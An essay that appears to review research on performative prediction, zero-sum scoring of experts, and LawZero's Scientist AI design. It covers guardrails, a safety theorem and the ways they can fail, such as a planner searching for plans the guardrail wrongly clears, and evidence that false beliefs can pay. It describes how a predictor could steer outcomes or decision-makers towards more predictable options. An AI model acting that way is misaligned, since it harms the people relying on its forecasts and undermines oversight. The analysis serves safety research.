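Suppose a forecaster announces each month how likely a bank is to suffer a run. Depositors who hear a high number rush to withdraw their money, so if she announces probability q, a run occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Her announcement is calibrated only if

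q = 0.1 + 0.8q,

which means q = 0.5. Her expected Brier score is

(0.1 + 0.8q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q).

Since q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, the only calibrated announcement gets the worst score of all.

| Announced probability | Actual probability of a run | Variance of the outcome | Squared calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
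| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The expected score is the sum of the two columns before it. By announcing 0 instead of 0.5, the forecaster accepts a calibration error of 0.01, but she makes the outcome much easier to predict, which improves her score by 0.16. She can announce 0 while privately believing, correctly, that the chance of a run is 10%, so her beliefs can be calibrated even though her announcements aren't.

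Announcing 0 and announcing 1 score equally well, although a run is nine times as likely after the second. If the probability of a run were slightly higher, at 0.12 + 0.8q, announcing 0 would score 0.12 and announcing 1 would score 0.08, where lower is better. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would then announce that a run was certain, and a run would follow 92% of the time.

Hudson reports, citing Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, gives a better expected score when the outcome's probabilities are more extreme, and so rewards a forecaster for making them more extreme. The announcements that score best are also typically ones the forecaster herself wouldn't believe after taking their effects into account.

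Weak influence does less damage, but it can still distort a forecast. If the probability of a run is 0.18 + 0.1q, the calibrated announcement is 0.2, but the best-scoring one is about 0.16, and runs then occur nearly 20% of the time. Lowering the announcement slightly from 0.2 makes the outcome more predictable roughly in proportion to the shift, while the penalty for miscalibration grows only with the square of the shift. A small shift therefore improves the score, though here by only about 0.001.

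A forecaster who follows the data behaves differently. Suppose she starts by announcing 0.9 and then always announces the frequency of runs that she last observed. Runs occur 82% of the time after the first announcement, so she announces 0.82, after which they occur about 76% of the time. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each round, so her announcements approach 0.5, where she is calibrated but gets the worst available score. Responding to evidence and maximising accuracy therefore lead to different announcements, but the conflict arises only if something selects announcements by the score they will get after people react.

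Hudson describes several ways this could happen in an AI system that nobody trained to influence the world. A model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or market competition might favour models that score well. A model trained on historical data, which it could not influence, might keep pursuing accuracy in a setting where its predictions can affect the outcome. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient-based training.

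### Experts who steer decisions

A forecast often affects the outcome only because someone bases a decision on it. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be calibrated, because any forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.13, but it doesn't exceed the threshold, so the patients don't get the extra care.

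The hospital could instead ask an expert for two predictions, the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and then choose. Once the choice is fixed, the prediction can't influence the outcome. But the hospital can only score the prediction for the option it takes, which gives the expert a reason to lie about the other one. If he honestly says 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital gives the extra care, and his expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If he says that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, so the lie is never scored and his honest prediction of 90% gets an expected score of 0.09. The expert has improved his score by steering the hospital towards the more predictable option, and the patient's risk of death is 90% instead of 20%.

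Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with a single expert if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Each way around it has a drawback. The hospital could reward the expert for good outcomes instead of accuracy, but then it would have to specify exactly how good every outcome is. Or it could choose at random often enough to test every prediction, but then it would sometimes have to choose options it knows are terrible.

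Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two experts and score each by how much more accurate he is than the others. An expert then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because this helps the others just as much. Suppose the hospital asks two experts and, for each option, believes the more favourable prediction. If both lie about the care, the hospital withholds it and they tie. But if one of them tells the truth, the hospital gives the care, and his expected score beats the liar's by (0.95 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.56. An expert can also get the hospital to withhold the care by falsely saying that the risk without it is only 10%, but he will then lose to an honest rival by (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64.

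Hudson proves that with this kind of scoring, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option she would most prefer and every expert predicts its results honestly. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only those that are zero-sum in this way can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The main proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, which real experts don't. It also allows some false predictions about options that nobody takes. The decision-maker can discourage those by sometimes choosing at random among the options she finds acceptable, without risking a terrible one. Having many options is less of a problem, because she can repeatedly split them into two groups and ask which group is better. A thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

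Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that advised a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. The training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by steering her choice. With ordinary scoring, they became very accurate about whichever action she took but less accurate about the eight actions overall, and her utility soon stopped rising. Zero-sum scoring made them more accurate overall, and her utility rose further. In a second experiment, networks that had already learned to steer her choice largely stopped doing so after zero-sum training. One version, in which the competing predictions differed slightly, worked better than only removing the reward for steering. These results are encouraging, but the environment was very simple.

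### Fitting beliefs to the world, but not the world to beliefs

Under zero-sum scoring, a system still pursues accuracy but gains nothing by influencing the outcome. Abram Demski has suggested a stricter idea of a purely epistemic system, in which no part would optimise for anything but accuracy. Accuracy would also have a one-way direction of fit, meaning that the system may adjust its beliefs to match the world but never the world to match its beliefs. This requires the optimisation to ignore the effects of the system's predictions.

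Konek and Levinstein apply a similar test to Emily, who must ask how well her credences fit the world as it is. In the bank example, a system with one-way fit would move its announcement towards the current frequency of runs, like the forecaster who follows the data. It would never count the fall in variance as a reason to announce 0.

Demski doesn't recommend building such a system without further safeguards, because it still influences the outcome while ignoring that influence. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.9 if the announced probability is above 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Announcing 0.9 and announcing 0.1 are then both calibrated, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.09. If a system with one-way fit starts at 0.9, perhaps because it learned from a period of panic, the monthly results will keep matching its forecast. Demski warns that such a system, if widely trusted, could accidentally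 create harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

He therefore thinks such systems should tell their users when more than one prediction would come true if made, and leave important choices between them to people. But he thinks even a "purely epistemic" system in effect makes some practical decisions, and should take some responsibility for making them well.

The forecaster can announce 0.1 rather than 0.9 because she wants the bank to survive. This needn't make anyone's beliefs less accurate, since both announcements are calibrated and score equally well. When the evidence leaves the choice open, a forecaster can use her goals to make it. She can't do so in the original example, where only one announcement is calibrated, or for the hospital's patients, where none is.

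### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, the most developed design for separating belief from goals, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of the proposal, describes AI systems designed to understand the world instead of pursuing goals in it. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into the actions available to a system, its preferences about outcomes and its intelligence. They want to make a system highly intelligent while limiting its actions and, above all, its preferences.

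The central component is a *predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account, in which the predictor should approximate the credences of an ideal reasoner who starts with a broad prior over causal models of the world and conditionalises on a fixed set of data.

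They call a predictor *honest* if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Its answers must depend only on the prior, the class of models it considers and the data, not on any preference about their effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data, a poor prior or too little computing power to approximate the ideal. Honesty in this sense is close to evidential responsiveness.

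People write most of the text available for training, and they often write to persuade or deceive. A model that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate their goals along with their knowledge. LawZero proposes rewriting the data so that each record is either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a report that someone said something. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would be recorded as a report that a certain society made this claim in a certain year. The predictor must judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, flooding the internet with such claims would then teach the predictor more about the people making them than about the shape of the Earth. Bengio and colleagues state what this rewriting has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

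### Training without regard to consequences

Accurate data doesn't stop a predictor from learning to influence what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariant training*, in which the downstream effects of a predictor's answers never influence which predictor the training selects. Developers can't reward a version of the predictor because its answers led to good results, or even because somebody forecast that they would. They also can't choose between saved versions by measuring each version's errors after release, since a version might make fewer errors by making the world more predictable. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about the future, including the effects of its own answers. Developers can use effects they later observe as data for a new training run, but not for the current one.

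A simple example shows why rewarding accuracy alone isn't enough. A counter moves one step left or right each turn, and a predictor announces the probability that it will move right. Any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one, so every announcement in that range is calibrated. A predictor whose goal was to get the counter to position 5 could steer it there using only calibrated forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

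Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of steering with a symmetry condition. If swapping left and right changes neither the past nor the prior, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions alike, so any pull towards position 5 must come with an equal pull towards position −5. It therefore can't drive the counter to 5 from both sides. It could still drive the counter to 0, which stays in place when left and right are swapped, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require only that the training process never favours one direction over the other, not that the predictor satisfies the condition throughout training, which would be unrealistic for a half-trained network.

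To deal with performative prediction, LawZero separates predicting what would happen from choosing what to announce. The developers ask only how likely a bank run would be if the system announced a given probability, such as 0 or 0.5. A good predictor would return 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. Ordinary software then looks for an announcement that matches the prediction it would lead to, which in this example is 0.5. If several announcements match, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.9, the software chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as which is less likely to cause harm.

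If no announcement matches the resulting risk, the software can choose the one that comes closest. In the hospital's case it would announce 70%, which denies the patients care. That announcement leads to a risk of 90%, a gap of 20 percentage points, while anything higher leads to a risk of 20% and a gap of at least 50 points. The hospital should instead ask for two predictions, the risk with care and the risk without it. A predictor with no stake in its score after release would have no incentive to misreport either.

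All of this depends on accurate answers about what would happen if the system made announcements that it won't make. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this accuracy remains an open problem. An agent that always takes the $5 bill has the same trouble predicting what would happen if it took the $10 bill. LawZero's predictor gains nothing by getting these answers wrong, but they could still be wrong.

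### Where the goals go

A system that only predicts can't plan an experiment or decide whether an answer is safe to release. In Scientist AI, these tasks are handled by a *scaffold*, which is code that queries the predictor, uses other tools and controls what leaves the system. Any goals are supposed to be written into the scaffold, where people can audit them. This matches the textbook model of choice, with the predictor supplying the credences and the scaffold supplying the utilities.

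The scaffold uses the predictor as a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. This isn't dishonest, because the predictor's 55% estimate doesn't change. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise argues that such a system may withhold information but won't lie.

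The guardrail measures the increase in risk in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, it roughly triples the odds and raises the log-odds by 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold that answer, even though the absolute risk is small. This measure suits rare disasters, where a large relative error can have almost no effect on a Brier score.

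A threshold for single answers doesn't limit the combined effect of many answers. Suppose the threshold is 1, and twenty answers each raise the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.5. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 22,000, so a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also set a limit for the whole deployment. They acknowledge that a system can meet the threshold on every answer and still exceed this limit, so developers would have to show separately that it doesn't.

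The scaffold also relies on silence being the safe option. Silence may be unsafe in an emergency, and the designers would then have to compare the answer with some other default.

### What the safety theorem assumes

An ideal predictor would have no goals, and neither would a randomly initialised one. A partly trained predictor might still be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues' theorem concerns how likely training is to produce one. They call a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers through the guardrail, rather than never answering, would increase the log-odds of harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. The ideal reasoner's credences determine the size of the increase.

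To state the theorem, imagine sorting randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands according to how far they are from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is a million, the probability is at most one in a million. If R is one in a thousand and C is a hundred, the theorem only guarantees that the probability is at most 10%.

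The proof is short. After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the share across all bands is also at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one accepts that C is limited. The safety case therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can directly compute either.

They expect R to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of a hundred users only if the guardrail misjudged a hundred critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

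That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate harm whenever the user sounds cheerful, could produce thousands of errors at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't need independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. The size of R therefore remains an open empirical question.

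They expect C to be small because of consequence-invariance. If training never receives information about what the predictor's answers cause, it can't directly favour predictors that cause harm. It could still favour them by accident, if dangerous predictors shared some feature that training rewards. Researchers could test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by looking for them among predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

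Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for anyone who doubts the claim about C. With enough computation, the predictor's credences should approach the ideal reasoner's, so the system will be safe if the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the same guardrail. But this argument applies only in the limit, and training might produce dangerous predictors before then.

Even if C and R are both tiny, the theorem leaves out several kinds of harm:

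- Honest mistakes that arise from too little data or computing power.
- Dangers that even an ideal reasoner couldn't recognise from the available data.
- Deliberate misuse, and queries designed to trick the system.
- Data or priors that somebody has manipulated to steer the predictions.
- Interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of one.

People also have to specify which outcomes count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues consider this very difficult and don't attempt it, though they argue the specification needn't be perfect for their purposes.

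### Objections to the design

One objection is that a capable predictor may develop goals even if nothing in its training rewards them. Demski argues that if a learning system can consider a rich enough range of hypotheses, some of them will describe agents. Testing predictions for truth can't rule these out, because an agent that predicted well during training would pass every test. Bengio and colleagues reply that to do serious harm, such an agent would eventually have to give many wrong answers about safety, which would count against it in training and require a kind of coordination they expect to be rare. Their reply is reasonable if the training data covers the relevant questions well, but it depends on the same unmeasured quantities as the theorem.

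A predictor might also hold information that its answers don't reveal. The problem of getting a system to report that information, instead of what a person would say, is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI has a component, the Explainer, that generates statements that might explain the data. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can use the results in its final answer, so an inspector can read some of the reasoning behind it. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could hold information that it never expresses in words.

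Even if the design works, it might not make the world safe. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded. An accurate predictor is useful to people with bad goals. For example, someone could repeatedly ask what an expert chemist would do next to make a drug and follow each answer. The user and the predictor would together form a capable agent, even though the predictor has no goals of its own. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose restricting access and refusing questions about what agents would do. These restrictions reduce misuse, but they also block some of the questions most useful to a planner.

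### Turning the predictor into an agent

A system that only answers questions may struggle to compete for users if companies can sell systems that act. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can search databases and run tools as long as the scaffold directs these activities. The scaffold may also take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the predictor to reject harmful ones.

Bengio has since made the stronger claim, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that the same kind of mathematics can be used to build an agent, trained in a way that also provides guarantees. The 2026 safety theorem doesn't establish this, because Bengio and colleagues put the design of agents outside the scope of their paper. They also warn that their design is meant to remove the pressure to steer outcomes, and that training the predictor itself through interaction and feedback would bring that pressure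 back. Training a language model to act can also make it worse at predicting, which is another reason to keep prediction and action separate.

A guarantee for an agent would have to deal with a problem that a predictor answering ordinary questions mostly avoids. The theorem treats scattered errors as fairly harmless because a serious disaster would need many of them to coincide. But a strong maximiser can find these errors by searching for plans that score well and pass the guardrail. If the predictor wrongly clears only one harmful plan in 10,000, a planner that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass. If harmful plans also tend to serve the planner's goals best, it will probably choose one of them.

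This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to estimates of harm instead of value. The predictor can be honest and well calibrated over all the plans, yet greatly underestimate the harm of the one the planner selects. Quantilisation or more cautious thresholds would help, but either would make the agent a weaker maximiser.

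## Evidence from people whose beliefs others can read

People react to published forecasts and to what they think someone believes or knows, even if that person never announces it. If others can read an agent's beliefs, those beliefs affect what others do as well as what the agent does, so a maximiser may have a reason to stay ignorant or to believe something false. The mind-reading children in Greaves's garden example are fictional, but real people do read one another's beliefs imperfectly, so researchers can measure how much people gain from false beliefs.

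### A player who loses by being informed

Wheeler discusses a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne. Rowan picks a row and Clara picks a column, without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs depend on which of two equally likely states holds. Each cell gives Rowan's payoff and then Clara's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Rowan plays Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
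| State 1, Rowan plays Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Rowan plays Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Rowan plays Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. If Rowan plays Bottom, Clara gets 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from Middle or Right. If he plays Top, she gets 2/3 from Left and an average of 1/2 from Middle or Right. Left is better for her in both cases, so she plays it. Rowan can work this out, so he plays Bottom, and they both get 2.

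Now suppose Clara learns the state and Rowan knows that she has. Whatever he does, her best choice is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2. Bottom would earn him 0, so he plays Top. They both get 1, which means the free information has halved Clara's payoff.

Clara loses because Rowan knows she is informed. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, considers the case in which Clara learns the state but Rowan wrongly thinks she hasn't. Rowan then plays Bottom and Clara gets 3. The payoffs also determine the outcome in the remaining case, in which Rowan wrongly thinks she is informed.

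| Clara's payoff | Rowan thinks she doesn't know the state | Rowan thinks she knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know it | 2 | 2/3 |
| She knows it | 3 | 1 |

Whatever Rowan thinks, Clara does better if she knows the state. But she always does worse if he thinks she knows it, and this loss is larger than the gain from knowing. Promising to play Left anyway wouldn't help her, because Left is never her best choice once she knows the state. If she could bind herself to Left, Rowan would play Bottom and she would get 2 again.

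The same thing can happen in business. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing, the first produces 6, knowing that the second will respond with 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second only 9.

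In the laboratory experiments of *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, pairs of participants could each find out for free which of two games they were about to play, and the experimenters told each participant what the other had decided. Participants recognised that declining the information could change how the other person played. But in some games, information benefits everyone. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies one such class, in which a single set of payoffs is best for all the players.

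Clara's situation gives her a reason to avoid evidence, but no reason to believe anything false. While she is uninformed, her credence of 0.5 in each state is calibrated.

### The leaky agent

A false belief can benefit the person who holds it if others can tell what that person believes. Wei Dai's online post *Epistemic vs Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who asks a hard-working estate agent who can't keep secrets to sell her house while she is away. If she tells him the lowest price she would accept, buyers will find out and offer no more, so she should give him a higher figure. Dai then supposes that the agent is her own future self and asks whether she would lie to herself if she could.

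Some readers replied that raising one's minimum price is a change of plan, not a lie. Dai therefore added a mortgage to the example. If the owner doesn't sell by a certain date, the bank will take the house, so she should accept any price above what she owes. But she would get a better price if she believed she owed more than she does.

Suppose she owes $200,000. The only buyer values the house at between $200,000 and $300,000, with every amount equally likely. He can tell how much she thinks she owes, and offers exactly that if the house is worth it to him. If she knows she owes $200,000, she gains nothing. If she thinks she owes $250,000, there is an even chance that he buys and she gains $50,000, for an average gain of $25,000. No other belief would give her a higher average gain. But with this belief, the sale falls through half the time, even though a lower price would have suited them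 both.

Commenters on the post pointed out other ways to get the same price. She could learn to hide what she knows, or she could sign a contract with a third party that makes it too expensive for her to sell for less than $250,000. Under such a contract, the buyer would still have to offer $250,000 even after reading her mind.

Another commenter doubted that the lie would last. If she knows that she tends to inflate such figures, she will adjust this one back down. To stay deceived, she has to forget what she did and ignore any bank statement that shows a different figure. She would then be wrong about the mortgage and also less responsive to evidence.

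Even if the lie works for one seller, it may not work if everybody tries it. Suppose the house is worth $240,000 to the buyer, so any price between $200,000 and $240,000 would benefit both sides. If the seller convinces herself that she owes $230,000 and the buyer convinces himself that the house is worth only $210,000, they won't agree on a price. One reply to Dai compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can easily tell who is defecting.

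### Overconfidence without an audience

Natural selection could favour false beliefs even if nobody calculates their benefits. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled a contest between two individuals for a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger gets the resource.

Each individual claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger. She misjudges her opponent's strength by ε, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. She may also misjudge her own strength by k, which is positive if she is overconfident and negative if underconfident. Individuals who do well become more common, and Johnson and Fowler worked out which populations would be stable.

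| Value of the resource divided by the cost of fighting | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident by ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or everyone unbiased if ε is small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident by ε, or, for moderate ε, a mixture of very underconfident and unbiased individuals |

They also ran simulations with normally distributed errors. Overconfidence took over when r/c was above about 0.7, and underconfidence took over when it was below. An unbiased population was stable only exactly at that threshold. When a fight's cost to the winner was a fifth of its cost to the loser, overconfidence took over once r exceeded about 0.45 times the loser's cost.

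In these results, the advantage of overconfidence comes from the rule that individuals must follow when deciding whether to claim, not from anyone reading anyone else's beliefs. Opponents can't see k, and Johnson and Fowler stress that the model has no bluffing.

To see why, suppose r is 2, c is 1 and everyone else is overconfident by ε. An unbiased individual thinks she is slightly weaker than her opponent, by less than ε. Under the rule she doesn't claim, and she gets 0. But she may have overestimated him. If ε is small compared with the usual differences in strength, there is about an even chance that she is really the stronger. If she claimed, one of three things would happen:

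- She is weaker (probability 1/2). He claims too, and she loses 1.
- She is stronger, but he also claims (probability 1/4). She wins the fight and gets 2 − 1 = 1.
- She is stronger, and he doesn't claim (probability 1/4). She gets 2.

On average, claiming is worth 0.25. The general formula is r/2 − 3c/4, which is positive when r/c exceeds 3/2, the same threshold as in the model. (Johnson and Fowler's supplement gives r/4 − 3c/4, because it assumes that she would lose every fight.)

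An overconfident individual claims the resource because she thinks she is stronger. A maximiser with accurate beliefs would also claim it, while knowing she had only an even chance of being stronger. Johnson and Fowler make a similar point, and suggest that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it is simpler than working out expected payoffs. Their model therefore shows why creatures that follow a fixed rule might become overconfident, but gives a maximiser no reason to.

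In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue that such explanations are still lacking in important respects, and that researchers need to distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes. We can't tell from behaviour alone which beliefs are biased. McKay and Efferson give the example of a man who approaches half the women he meets. Whether he is too bold or too timid depends on how often approaching would have succeeded.

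### Bluffing as an alternative

In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let players overrate their own ability and, separately, display more ability than they have. A player claims a resource if she rates her own ability above the ability her opponent displays. Players copy the habits of more successful neighbours. In some versions, players who fight may be punished for bluffing. The punishment resets both their bluffing and their overconfidence to the lowest levels in the population.

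Without punishment, bluffing and overconfidence both became extreme, and the players who bluffed least died out first. Bluffing always reached a higher level than overconfidence and was harder to eliminate. When punishment was certain and fights were frequent, overconfidence almost vanished, but bluffing survived if players had many neighbours. Li and colleagues explain that bluffing benefits a player immediately.

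Overconfidence is useful in this model partly because everybody else is bluffing. Suppose every player displays 0.5 more ability than she has. A player who rates herself accurately will back down from many opponents she could beat. If she overrates herself by 0.5, the two errors cancel, and she claims exactly when she is stronger. But a player who could subtract 0.5 from every display would make the same choices with accurate beliefs. The players in this model can't do that, because they have to follow a claiming rule that treats displays as accurate.

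### Believing before persuading

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception helps people deceive others. Someone who knows she is lying may give herself away, so she will be more convincing if she believes what she says. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid the cues that can reveal a conscious lie.

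Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested whether self-deception helps people persuade others. They gave people a persuasive task and measured how they processed information and how persuasive they were. They found that wanting to persuade others can lead people to gather information selectively and distort their own beliefs, and concluded that self-deception does help people persuade. However, selective research can also give a persuader better arguments, which would help her even if she didn't believe them.

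Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, separated belief from argument more carefully. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. A second experiment repeated this stage with 400 people.

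| | Average belief, not expecting to persuade | Average belief, expecting to persuade | Difference in percentage points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 57.8% | 62.0% | 4.2 | 0.23 |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 54.4% | 60.8% | 6.4 | 0.32 |

The first result is fragile, because its p-value was 0.049 and it loses significance at the 5% level if one participant, who gave a probability of 5%, is excluded. The follow-up result is stronger (p = 0.006), and the difference across both experiments is very unlikely to be due to chance. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying, and found no evidence for them.

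Two people in every four are in the top two, so calibrated beliefs would have averaged 50%. Both groups were therefore overconfident, including the people who didn't expect to persuade anyone. The prospect of persuading accounts for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence in the main experiment and just over half in the follow-up. The rest must have another explanation, such as the pleasure of thinking well of oneself.

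### Whether confidence persuades

The main experiment tested whether confidence helped. Before the meetings, a computer showed each contestant a coloured ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball, and the others had a 25% chance. Luck therefore made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. In each meeting, a contestant could only state a probability that she was in the top two. The listeners, acting as employers, then gave their own estimates and earned more if these were accurate.

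Among contestants who had done equally well, employers' estimates were about 5.7 percentage points higher for those who saw a black ball. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Much of this effect remained after they controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so employers were apparently also responding to her manner. These figures come from 384 evaluations of 96 contestants.

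On these figures, the self-deception found in the two experiments would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points. Even that assumes self-deceived confidence is as persuasive as confidence based on evidence. A contestant who became more confident after seeing a black ball was responding correctly to good news, even if the ball was misleading. The experiment shows that sincere confidence persuades, but not that confidence held against the evidence does.

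Another 48 contestants met employers who had just had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. These employers seemed to judge true performance well and ignore confidence. That would be a serious problem for Trivers's theory, but by chance very few of these contestants saw a misleading ball, so it is hard to separate the effects of confidence and performance.

The experiment also penalised errors very lightly. Holding a belief that was 12 points too high instead of 8 cost a participant about one cent on average. Outside the laboratory, someone may rely on the same belief when deciding whether to take a difficult job or start a company. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggests that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. He also questions whether such biases count as self-deception, since no part of a person is deliberately fooling another.

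### What an observer can see

An agent that can keep its beliefs private has none of these reasons for error. Clara would want to learn the state in secret. The homeowner could hold out for $250,000 while knowing that she owes $200,000, and a contestant with perfect control of her face and voice could sound certain when she wasn't. (Lying may be wrong for other reasons, but it doesn't require self-deception.) People have less control, and practising a lie takes effort, so a false belief may sometimes be the easiest way for them to be convincing.

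If observers can see everything, including how the agent came by its beliefs, a false belief no longer helps to persuade them. An employer who knew that a contestant had talked herself into being confident would have no reason to raise his estimate. Even if he didn't know, he could allow for people's tendency to exaggerate. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, object that Trivers's account doesn't explain why people believe sincere messages when self-deception is so common. If employers discount everyone's confidence, they will underrate contestants who are honest with themselves, which gives those contestants a reason to exaggerate too. But the employers' four estimates had to add up to 200%, so if all four contestants became equally more persuasive, none of them would gain.

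The homeowner's false belief would still help her if the buyer could read it, because it works as a commitment. Even if he knows that she really owes $200,000, he also knows that she will refuse anything below $250,000. A contract binding her to that minimum would give her the same bargaining power and leave her beliefs accurate, so she has a reason to deceive herself only if she can't make one. A strong maximiser would look for such contracts first, because its other decisions may depend on knowing what it owes.

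## Experiments with language models trained to achieve goals

Experimenters can take a language model that has only learned to predict text, train it to earn a reward, and compare its calibration before and after. They can then change the reward and repeat the experiment. This is close to recreating the same person with different motives, which experimenters can't do with people, although they can pay people to persuade others.

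It is hard to establish what such a model believes. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information available when it judges whether those conclusions are justified. These can differ. For example, a model might contain good evidence that its answer is wrong, state that it is 95% confident, and then decline a bet on the answer.

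### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The usual training penalty is the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the model does best by giving each token the probability that the evidence supports. Developers then apply *reinforcement learning*, which reinforces outputs that earned a high reward, making them more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward reflects people's preferences among responses.

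OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is often cited for the claim that this second stage worsens calibration. For example, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they write that the usual reinforcement learning objectives often reduce calibration.

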